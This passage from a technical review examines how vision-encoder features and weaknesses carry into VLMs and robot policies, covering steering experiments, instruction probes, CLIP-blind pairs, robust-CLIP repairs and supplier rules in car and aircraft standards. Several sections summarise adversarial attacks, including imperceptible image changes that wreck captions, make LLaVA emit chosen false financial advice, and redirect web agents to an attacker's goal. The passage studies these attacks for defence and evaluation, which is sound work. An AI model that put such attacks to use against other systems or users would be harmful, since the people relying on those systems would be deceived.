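of the range between the two reference values. The paper gives the improvement as about 22%, which matches the rise as a share of the starting score, 0.212. With 1,000 real photographs and ten features, the score rose from 0.211 to 0.263, or 53% of the range.

So features found in CLIP help predict what LLaVA will output. But the effect varied between features. The steered scores had a standard deviation of 0.036, so a feature one standard deviation below average scored 0.223, barely above the unsteered average. CLIP also supplied the features and the similarity scores, which may inflate the result.

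The intervention was much stronger than what a photograph would normally cause. This version of CLIP divides an image into 576 patches, and the researchers set the pencil feature on all of them, whereas a real pencil might cover ten.

The steering method also doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the rebuilt vectors, so LLaVA loses that part of its input. The closest SAE with a published $R^2$, which has the same size and layer but was trained on class tokens, explains 76.6% of the variation. LLaVA could evidently still recognise strawberries without the missing part, but that doesn't show it could tell a gloved hand from a tool, which may depend on what is missing.

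Robot policies can be much less tolerant. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes an SAE for π0.5 that was applied to the average of the policy's 50 action tokens. Its $R^2$ was above 0.95, but inserting it into the policy reduced the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between tokens that distinguish approaching an object from handling it.

### How many features have a clear effect

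Joseph and colleagues steered 12,000 CLIP features and got a result typical of the deeper layers, where 10 to 15% of features count as steerable. A feature counts as steerable if it scores at least 0.10. The score is $1/n$ when steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ concepts, so a steerable feature must concentrate its effect on roughly ten concepts or fewer. Only about 100 of the 12,000 features moved all the probability to a single concept.

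Even a feature that passes may not have a simple meaning. It could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally, because the score ignores whether the concepts are related. Still, SAE features gave much better control than CLIP's individual neurons. Steering a sampled quarter of the features reached about 550 concepts from a vocabulary of 5,000, while steering a sampled quarter of the neurons reached about 50.

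These figures describe CLIP's own image classifications. A language model receives different vectors and may respond to features that don't affect CLIP's classifications, so the share of steerable features inside LLaVA could be higher or lower. Still, at least 85% of the features failed the test on the output CLIP was trained to produce, and a feature chosen because its top images show hands may be among those that failed. Swann and colleagues similarly found that many features in π0.5 with clear patterns of activity had little predictable effect.

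A system may use a feature even when intervening on that feature has no effect, because other features may carry the same information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that switching off single features in robot policies had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. The paper takes this as a sign that the policies spread each concept over several features.

### Training systems to be easier to steer

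The LLaVA experiments added an SAE to an existing model. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained a new CLIP whose output is already sparse. They widened its output vector from 768 numbers to 55,296 and set all negative numbers to zero. In the sparser of their two large models, only about 260 of the numbers are active for a typical image. That model averaged 75.1% accuracy on six standard classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison.

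A connector joins this encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the sparse features directly as input, so a proof has no reconstruction error to account for.

To test steering, Qin and colleagues asked the system to name the main subject of each of 50,000 photographs. For each one, they switched off the features most associated with the correct label and boosted those of another label chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. But boosting several features strongly often made the model malfunction and produce abnormally long answers, so they settled on boosting only one or two, at moderate strength.

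The test doesn't isolate the effect of switching features off, because every run also boosted other features, and the answers moved further from the correct label as the boost grew stronger. The findings also don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, so a builder would have to adopt the new encoder to apply them.

Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and train the connector differently. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) use an SAE that other researchers trained on a language model's activations on text, and whose features already have labels such as "dog". They freeze the encoder and language model, and train the connector with an added penalty that pushes it to produce image tokens this SAE can reconstruct.

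They then tried to make the system describe a different object, or omit the object, by adding or subtracting a labelled direction at the patches where the object appears. A separate language model judged the resulting descriptions of 100 photographs. The table shows how many edits were clean, how many worked but introduced invented details, and how many failed. The last row uses the steering method from the LLaVA experiments.

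| Encoder and method | Replacing an object: clean / with inventions / failed | Removing an object: clean / with inventions / failed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, connector trained with the penalty | 59 / 28 / 13 | 47 / 49 / 4 |
| DINOv2, ordinary connector | 3 / 0 / 97 | 10 / 2 / 88 |
| CLIP, connector trained with the penalty | 7 / 4 / 89 | 18 / 4 / 78 |
| CLIP, features changed in the encoder | 8 / 49 / 43 | 11 / 84 / 5 |

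The first two rows use the same frozen encoder and frozen language model. Changing only how the connector was trained raised the number of successful replacements from 3 to 87. No study of DINOv2 alone could have predicted this difference. With the ordinary connector, the image tokens didn't carry information about the objects along the directions that the text SAE had labelled, though the system may still have had that information.

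CLIP did badly even with the penalty, apparently because its patch tokens don't keep information about an object in the patches that show it. When a labelled feature matched an object in the picture, the token that activated it most lay inside the object's box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% of the time with CLIP. Editing the patches that show a cat has little effect if other patches carry the information about the cat.

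Many of the successful edits had side effects. After Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a picture of a couch, the system described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. Someone checking only whether the word "cat" had disappeared would have counted this as a perfect result.

### Instructions that policies encode but don't follow

Steering changes the vectors directly. A less invasive test changes the system's input and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to four robot policies. Two were VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The others, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict how the scene will look.

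In LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks, each scene contains several objects, but the training demonstrations for that scene always use the same one. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed, asked the robot for a different object, such as milk instead of ketchup, and recorded which object it made a committed attempt to reach or handle. The new object was visible, within reach and familiar from training.

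| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four policies succeed at least 98% of the time in LIBERO-Object when given the original instructions. An ordinary test would therefore suggest that they follow instructions very well.

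The policies retained the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors for the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T, and describe the probes' accuracy at identifying the requested object as "essentially perfect" both before and after fine-tuning. This test is fairly easy, since the instruction names the object and the simulation had only 60 combinations of scene and object, but it rules out the explanation that the name disappears before it can affect the robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports probes that identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in a separate set of policies.

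The policies did respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene gives less indication of the task, success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Asking for a different object also changed the movements that Jiang and colleagues decoded from the policies' intermediate layers, though they measured this in only one episode per policy.

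We therefore distinguish three properties. Information is *encoded* if a probe can recover it from the system's vectors. It is *influential* if changing it changes the output in at least some cases. It is *controlling*, as the use condition requires, if the output matches it in every case in a stated set. The requested object's name was encoded and influential in π0.5 but far from controlling, because the robot went for that object in only 13% of the simulated trials.

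*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that π0.5, when told not to do a task, did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The policies tested also differed greatly in how much they needed an instruction. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of its LIBERO-Object trials, π0.5 completed 31.6%, and the small policy SmolVLA completed none. A use condition established for one policy may therefore be false for another that receives the same input.

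Jiang and colleagues looked inside the policies for causes of the failure. In LIBERO, the instruction supplied only 26 to 28% of what π0.5's action expert took in through attention. This small share doesn't by itself explain the failure, because a stop signal could be a tiny part of the input and still completely control the robot. They also found that π0.5's instruction vectors grouped by requested object before fine-tuning, but mostly by scene in the middle layers afterwards. This is consistent with the robot's tendency to do the task associated with the scene, though they don't claim that the regrouping causes it.

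This evidence concerns language, not the image encoder. Visual information influences these policies more than language does, so a robot might respond more reliably to a visible hand than to a changed noun. But the likely cause could affect both, because training does little to make a policy follow an instruction or hand signal if it can reproduce the demonstrations without it.

### Control by location instead of by object

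An intervention can have a strong, repeatable effect and still mislead researchers about what the changed vectors represent. In its main experiment, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* records the vectors in a policy's action-generating layers during one task. It then overwrites the policy's vectors with the recorded ones while the robot faces a different scene and instruction. The paper scores how often the resulting movement is closer to the recorded task than to the new one, excluding near-ties.

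The score for π0.5 was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes, but the robot completed the new task in only 2.6% of them. The scores were 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Leaving out near-ties makes a large difference for some policies. In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were near-ties, compared with 0.3% in π0.5. Random vectors of the same size had only a chance-level effect, so the recorded vectors did more than disturb the robot.

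The researchers repeated the experiment on a real arm using π0.5. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the stacking vectors injected, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction was about the toy. When the instruction was to stack blocks and the toy vectors were injected, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials. The arm did the wrong task in none of the 49 trials without injection and in one of the 48 trials with random vectors.

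The injected vectors controlled the arm by location, not by object. The researchers tested this by moving the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it either closed on empty air or picked up a different block. Without injection, the policy found the object in its new place. If the object had stayed put, the arm would have moved the same way whether the vectors meant a location or an instruction such as "pick up the toy" or "stack the blocks".

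These experiments change the layers that produce actions, so they don't show how a policy uses an encoder feature. But it is easy to make the same mistake with an encoder feature. Suppose a "hand" feature slows the arm in every test, and all the test images show people reaching in from the left. The feature might instead represent movement on the left side of the bench, and the arm might not slow for someone reaching in from the right. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need images for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

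### One encoder in two robot policies

Interventions can also replace the whole encoder. Zeng and She put each of four frozen encoders into SmolVLA, which has 450 million weights, and π0.5, which has about 3.3 billion. They averaged neighbouring patch vectors to match the number of tokens each policy takes as input, then trained only a small linear connector for 2,000 steps, keeping the language model and action expert frozen.

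The table gives the average squared difference between predicted and recorded movements, so lower values are better. The spatial tasks vary where objects are, and the object tasks vary which objects appear.

| Encoder | SmolVLA, spatial | SmolVLA, object | π0.5, spatial | π0.5, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
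| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was the best encoder in SmolVLA on both sets of tasks. In π0.5, DINOv2 was best on the spatial tasks, and the top three encoders were nearly tied on the object tasks. Zeng and She conclude that the best encoder for a small policy is not reliably the best for a larger one.

The evidence for an actual reversal is weak. DINOv2's lead over SigLIP on π0.5's spatial tasks is 0.0011, smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and in one of the three runs the two encoders scored almost the same. A small policy may still be useful for ruling out bad encoders, since RepViT came last in every column.

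The measurements are also offline, so the robot never acts on the predictions. Zeng and She had no useful success rates because the released versions of the policies were made for a different arm and almost never succeed in this simulator. A lower average error does not necessarily mean that the robot performs better, since a small error at the moment of grasping can matter more than a large one while the arm moves through empty space.

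The procedure for attaching an encoder changed the error much more than the choice between SigLIP and DINOv2 did. When Zeng and She put each policy's original encoder through the same averaging and new connector, the error rose by 45 to 56% in SmolVLA and fell by 50 to 52% in π0.5. DINOv2's lead over SigLIP on the spatial tasks in π0.5 was only 4%. With the best replacement encoders, π0.5's error was 42 to 43% lower than the unmodified policy's, but the procedure alone lowered it more, so there is no sign that these encoders were better than the original.

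SigLIP performed best in SmolVLA despite having the lowest published ImageNet accuracy of the four encoders, although those accuracy figures come from different kinds of test. The connector and the rest of the policy affect how much of an encoder's information is useful, which gives builders another reason not to judge an encoder in isolation.

### What steering can establish about the use condition

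For the robot arm near hands, the use condition requires the arm to slow in every permitted case where the hand feature's activation $s$ is at least 4. A steering experiment can show that the feature affects the arm's speed, and a single such case in which the arm fails to slow disproves the condition. Steering is therefore a good way to reject a proposed guarantee before anyone spends time trying to prove it.

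Successes say less, partly because researchers often steer much harder than a real image would. As an invented example, suppose the arm slows when

$$2s - r \ge 4,$$

where $r$ is the activation of a feature for a falling cup. If researchers set $s$ to 100, the arm slows for any $r$ up to 196, and thousands of tests might all succeed. For a real hand with $s = 4$, the arm slows only if $r$ is 4 or less. The tests would correctly show that the hand feature affects the arm, and would completely miss the failure that matters.

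A better test would set $s$ to 4, the lowest value the contract allows, only on patches that a hand would cover. The researchers could then search for instructions, objects and arm positions that prevent the arm from slowing. This search finds more failures than random testing, but like the attacks on encoders described earlier, it can miss some.

Researchers can lower the feature to test whether the policy needs it to slow the arm. If the arm still slows for a visible hand after they set $s$ to zero, the policy has some other evidence of the hand. That may be good for safety, but a proof based on this feature would leave out what makes the arm slow. If the arm no longer slows, the policy needed the feature in those images, though it might still ignore the feature in others.

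Repeated successful tests can support a probabilistic guarantee, as they can for a probe, but only if the tests resemble the robot's work, including in how strongly real hands activate the feature. Kravets and colleagues edited 100 photographs, which is too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, even if every edit had worked.

There is one situation in which a single steering result does apply to every input. If everything after the encoder is linear, with a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$, then adding an amount $\alpha$ of a feature's direction $n$ to the encoder's output $z$ always has the same effect:

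$$\big(W(z+\alpha n)+b\big) - \big(Wz+b\big) = \alpha Wn.$$

The vector $z$ cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on which image the researchers used. A simple hand detector can have this form. In a policy with dozens of non-linear layers, $z$ doesn't cancel, so the same change to a feature can slow the arm in one scene and have no effect in another.

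## Stress tests of weaknesses shared through an encoder

Steering requires access to a system's internal vectors. A simpler test is to show the whole system an image on which the encoder is known to fail. If the system fails too, the same image is worth trying on every other product that uses the encoder.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024). It uses "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. Tong and colleagues wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs in the study, only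 GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing.

The questions fall into nine kinds, such as counting, orientation and viewpoint. Across these kinds, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, correlated above 0.7 with CLIP's own scores at matching similar images to captions. This suggests that the VLMs inherited CLIP's weaknesses, but with only nine points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The shared weaknesses may also have a common cause. Captions rarely mention which way a dog faces, so CLIP and a language model could each fail to learn it.

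Newer encoders do better on the caption test, which has 135 pairs. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of them correctly, SigLIP 37.8%, and the best encoder in the study 39.3%. Repairs to CLIP itself have had modest effects. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) made three versions of CLIP more like DINOv2 and gained 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four more pairs, although it concludes that this "greatly overcomes" CLIP's shortcomings.

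More recent VLMs still score low on the original questions. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports 38.3% for a VLM built on SigLIP 2, 26.0% for one built on CLIP and 26.7% for one built on DINOv2. A different training method raised these scores to 43.7%, 37.0% and 28.0%. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA with SigLIP scored 43.3%, which rose to 50.7% after a change to how the encoder represents positions. The same change lowered its score on a counting test from 58.1% to 48.3%. These are fairly small research models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current assistants.

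The DINOv2 result is the most surprising. Tong and colleagues chose every pair in this test so that DINOv2 would give its two images clearly different vectors, yet the VLM built on DINOv2 did hardly better than the one built on CLIP. The rest of the system failed to use the differences between the vectors.

### Similar vectors can still carry the difference

The rest of a system can't separate two images whose vectors are identical, but the vectors of a CLIP-blind pair are only similar. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, which is 0.32 when $s = 0.95$ and 0.14 when $s = 0.99$. If the small difference between, say, left and right always has the same direction, a connector can learn to magnify it.

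LLaVA-1.5 seems to recover differences of this kind. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* examines pairs of images that differ in whether an object is on the left or the right. The two images' CLIP vectors have an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP chooses the right caption no more often than chance. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder and is right nearly 100% of the time. It has the advantage of using CLIP's patch tokens, whereas CLIP matches captions using its summary vector.

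High similarity is not necessarily a mistake. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels can share enough other concepts to justify the similarity. For example, photographs of one dog facing in opposite directions are alike in most respects.

A much larger comparison also suggests that raw similarity is a poor guide. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 VLMs from 70 frozen encoders and three language models. Measures of the encoder alone had rank correlations of only 0.48 to 0.60 with the VLMs' average scores on 11 benchmarks. The researchers' own measure, RAVEL, scores how often images that are close together in the encoder's output have captions that are close together in the language model's output. Its correlations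 were 0.82 to 0.90.

Much of RAVEL's advantage comes from whitening, which rescales the vectors so that a few dominant directions no longer determine which images count as similar. Whitening alone raised the average correlation of an older measure from 0.19 to 0.78. If a few directions dominate CLIP's vectors too, we may be able to infer little from a similarity of 0.95 about what a language model can recover from the other directions. But RAVEL predicts only average scores, so it can help a builder choose an encoder but doesn't identify the images on which the finished system will fail.

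### Image changes chosen against the encoder alone

CLIP-blind pairs are natural photographs. Other tests alter images too slightly for people to notice, in ways chosen to disturb the encoder's output as much as possible. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose such alterations using only CLIP, without the language model, the question or the correct answer, and changed no colour value by more than 4/255. The table gives scores before and after the alterations. Caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there.

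| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | OpenFlamingo 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 → 7.1 | 119.2 → 6.5 | 79.7 → 3.7 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 → 6.3 | 77.1 → 5.7 | 60.1 → 3.2 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 37.1 → 10.1 | 39.0 → 8.6 | 23.8 → 5.7 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 74.5 → 38.4 | 75.6 → 37.6 | 48.5 → 32.8 |
| POPE | 84.5 → 42.8 | 84.1 → 44.7 | 65.7 → 59.6 |

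LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models and connectors but the same CLIP encoder, and the encoder's weakness affected all three systems on every test. The damage varied widely. Captions became almost worthless, while OpenFlamingo lost only 6 points on POPE. Answers to general questions suffered less than captions, probably because a model can often guess a plausible answer from the question. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA paid more attention to the instruction when answering questions than when writing captions.

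The damage also depended on which CLIP output the alterations targeted. LLaVA 7B's caption score was 25.5 when they were chosen to disturb the summary vector, but 7.1 when they were chosen to disturb the patch tokens, which LLaVA takes as input.

Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear connector $W$ can't remove such a disturbance if its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is above zero. If the encoder's output changes by $\Delta$, the language model's input changes by at least

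$$\|W\Delta\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\|\Delta\|.$$

This is a lower limit on how much a layer stretches a change, whereas the earlier theorems used an upper limit. It guarantees that the change reaches the language model, but not that the answer will be wrong. The evidence for wrong answers is in the table.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found fixed patterns that can each be added to almost any photograph to degrade the performance of many CLIP encoders and of VLMs built on such encoders. The patterns affected classification, image search, captioning and question answering, including in models that the researchers hadn't used to find them. The effect grew as the researchers increased the number of encoders used to find the patterns from 16 to 64. Switching to a differently trained version of CLIP may therefore not remove the weakness.

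### Putting a more robust CLIP into existing systems

If systems inherit an encoder's weakness, they might also inherit a repair. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP to resist small alterations and then put it into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining either system. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$L(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E_{\text{new}}(z) - E_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2,$$

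where $x$ is an unaltered image and $z$ is any version of it in which no colour value has changed by more than $\epsilon$. The new encoder must therefore give an altered image nearly the same vector that the *old* encoder gave the original.

A bound on $L(x)$ limits both how far fine-tuning has moved the encoder's output for an image $x$ and how much alterations to $x$ can change that output. Suppose $L(x) \le \eta^2$. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions, so its new vector lies within $\eta$ of its old one. LLaVA therefore receives almost the input it was trained to use, which is why the other parts could stay as they were. The new vector of every altered version also lies within $\eta$ of that old vector, so no alteration can move the new encoder's output by more than $2\eta$.

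An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to keep classifying altered ImageNet photographs correctly. Its loss depends only on the directions of CLIP's vectors, so training can change their lengths freely, and LLaVA's connector is sensitive to length. LLaVA's average score on unaltered images fell from 76.2 to 61.6 with TeCoA and to 71.1 with FARE trained at the same strength. The next table gives averages over two captioning and two question-answering tests.

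| System | Encoder | Unaltered images | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | Original CLIP | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
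| OpenFlamingo 9B | FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

In a separate test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with the version of FARE trained at 4/255. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

It isn't a certificate, though, because training reduces the average of $L(x)$ over ImageNet photographs, not its largest value over a stated set $X$. Both training and testing also estimate the maximum over $z$ by searching. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that their results on jailbreaks, images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, might overestimate its robustness.

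The ImageNet average also doesn't reflect large changes on other data. With FARE trained at 2/255, CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell only from 74.9% to 74.2%, but its accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. The interface didn't match exactly either, because according to Mei and colleagues, robust-CLIP training works on the class token, while LLaVA reads patch tokens. The replacement still worked fairly well, although the training loss didn't ensure that it would.

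### Robust encoders as a source of stronger attacks

Mei and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one encoder would fool systems built on another. The table gives COCO caption scores. Both robust encoders were trained at 4/255. The alterations went up to 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the other three systems, which use different encoders.

| Images altered against | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
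|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images altered to fool the original CLIP did little harm to LLaVA with FARE, mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL, but images altered to fool the robust encoders harmed every system in the table. Mei and colleagues suggest that superficial changes can fool the original CLIP by exploiting fragile features particular to it, while fooling a robust encoder takes changes that disrupt what many encoders have in common. Publishing a robust encoder therefore protects the products that adopt it, but also gives attackers a better tool against products that don't.

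The column for LLaVA with FARE also shows that a test can overstate a system's resistance to attack. The search against FARE's own encoder reduced the caption score to 48.6, but images altered to attack TeCoA reduced it to 25.1. The direct search therefore missed much more damaging alterations within the same limit of 8/255.

### Weaknesses that other components add

Software agents contain more components, and some of them process the same images. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested agents that shop and browse on realistic websites. The attacker could alter only one product picture, which took up less than 5% of the page, and succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal instead of the user's. The agents used GPT-4o, so the attack success rates don't describe current agents, but how errors moved between components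 is still informative.

One agent, built on GPT-4o, used a small public model to caption the pictures on a page. The attack put the attacker's message into 92% of the captions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks, so GPT-4o evidently ignored about two-thirds of the corrupted captions. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, images altered to fool public CLIP encoders corrupted 38% of them, and the attack succeeded in 19% of the tasks. Without captions, it succeeded in 10%. So weaknesses found in CLIP can carry over to a closed model whose encoder the attacker has never seen, though much less reliably.

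Wu and colleagues then added either an evaluator or a value function to the agent with the public captioner. The evaluator checks whether the agent has done what the user asked, and can have it try again. The value function scores several possible actions so that the agent can choose the best. The table shows the attacker's success rate.

| Added component | Neither added | Attack reaches only the original agent | Attack reaches both | Attack reaches only the added component |
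|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Each component stopped some of the errors on clean input, but on corrupted input it made the agent less safe than it had been without the component. The corrupted evaluator accepted more harmful actions and rejected some harmless ones, with advice that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. The last column contains failures that only the new component could have caused.

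Wu and colleagues summarise each connection between components with a number $\lambda$. For captions, $\lambda$ is the share that would lead to the attacker's goal if every later component followed them perfectly. No later component can raise the success rate above $\lambda$, unless the attack also reaches that component by another route. One measurement of $\lambda$ therefore applies to every system with the same earlier parts.

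They reuse it to assess a defence in which GPT-4o captions each picture separately and overrides any text that disagrees. The defence cut the success rate of the attack on the public captioner to almost zero. But images altered against CLIP had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so the limit for an attacker who switched to that method is 38%. This is useful compositional reasoning, although $\lambda$ comes from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could raise $\lambda$.

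The experiments covered only web agents, but they are relevant to the workbench robot's design. A hand detector that uses a frozen copy of the policy's encoder can be wrong about the same images as the policy. Suppose each misses 1% of hands. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a hand 0.01% of the time. If the encoder causes all the mistakes, both miss it 1% of the time, and the detector adds nothing. A different encoder would probably help, but images that fool one encoder can fool others, so a light curtain would be a better second safeguard.

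### Why a failure says more than a clean record

One failure within the stated set of inputs disproves a guarantee about a system. When an encoder fails on an image, the builders of every system that uses the encoder can test their systems on that image. Passing all the known tests doesn't prove the guarantee, because the system may still fail on an image that nobody has tried.

Passing every test of known failures also does not establish a system's error rate. The earlier bound for a probe that made no mistakes on 3,000 images required independent images from a stated distribution, but researchers choose stress tests because they are hard. For the same reason, a VLM that fails on 60% of CLIP-blind pairs may fail on very few ordinary photographs.

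A model that resists one kind of failure may not resist another. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* and found that versions of CLIP trained to resist small image alterations did worse than standard CLIP on two sets of unaltered photographs. They scored 34.2% on pictures that other classifiers tend to get wrong and 31.6% on objects carrying misleading written labels. SigLIP 2, which had no such training, did best overall.

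A warning also depends on what the rest of the system does, unless the encoder's outputs are identical. The system may simply ignore the affected part of the image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared the patches that received most attention in CLIP with those that received most in LLaVA, which uses that version of CLIP. They took the top 20% from each and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.112. Two random sets would give

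$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.111,$$

so the two models agreed no more than chance. Attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses, but the researchers also found that hiding random patches did only moderate damage to captions. An encoder error confined to a few patches may never affect the answer.

The language model may also correct an encoder's error. Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted attention in three VLMs built on CLIP and concluded that language models can make up for some weak visual features (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). *Blinded by Language* reports that VLMs did better than their encoders at counting and understanding relations between objects.

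But the same study found VLMs 10 to 15% less accurate than their encoders at recognising objects, so the language model can also add errors. The study attributes part of the gap to answers in the wrong format. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. A direct readout of the encoder did well, while the VLMs were close to guessing. Probes at every layer of the VLM were about as accurate as probes on the encoder, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model had the information but failed to use it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the accuracy of several VLM families without training, by highlighting image regions that the models had already attended to in their deeper layers. For tasks like these, even perfect results from the encoder would be weak evidence about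 how well the whole system performs.

Checking a warning is much easier than proving a guarantee, because it only requires testing the whole system on the image in question. If the robot's encoder misses a certain gloved hand, the builder can put that glove on a dummy hand and move it towards the gripper. If the arm doesn't slow, the guarantee is false. If it slows, the builder still has to find out why, since the arm may have responded to a bare wrist that a longer glove would cover.

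## How engineering practice and law treat evidence about reused components

The builder who tries that glove on the robot probably didn't train the encoder, and the encoder's supplier probably doesn't know about the robot. Makers of cars and aircraft have the same problem with chips and operating systems, so their industries have rules for what a supplier must state and what the builder must check.

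### Car parts designed for no particular car

ISO 26262, a widely used safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Training material from the chip maker NXP attributes the term to Part 10 of the standard. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, defines it as a safety-related element "not developed in the context of a specific item", where an item is roughly one function of a vehicle, such as braking.

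Since the supplier doesn't know the vehicle, it has to make assumptions about how others will use the part. Under Microchip's rule, the system integrator, the company that builds the part into a product, must verify and fulfil all these assumptions. Suppose a supplier tested a chip on the assumption that it stays below a certain temperature. If the car maker mounts it somewhere hotter, the supplier's tests no longer support the car's safety argument, even if the chip keeps working. Engineers still design parts around assumptions about their use. For example, *SEooC-Based Design Framework for Integrated EV Power Conversion Systems under ISO 26262* (2026) applies this approach to inverters and chargers for electric cars.

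For software, Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists four tasks for the integrator: checking the supplier's assumptions against the target system, checking that the supplier's specification matches what the vehicle needs, verifying that the software runs correctly on the target, and running integration tests specific to the vehicle. The article also calls for a test suite to check that the software behaves identically before and after integration.

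For an encoder, that suite could be a set of reference images with their expected vectors. Comparing the weights files wouldn't be enough, because a robot might resize images differently or round numbers more coarsely to save time, and either would change the vectors without changing the weights file.

### Software that moves between aircraft

*Reusable Software Components*, a 2004 advisory circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists as active, describes one acceptable way to reuse software and its safety evidence across companies.

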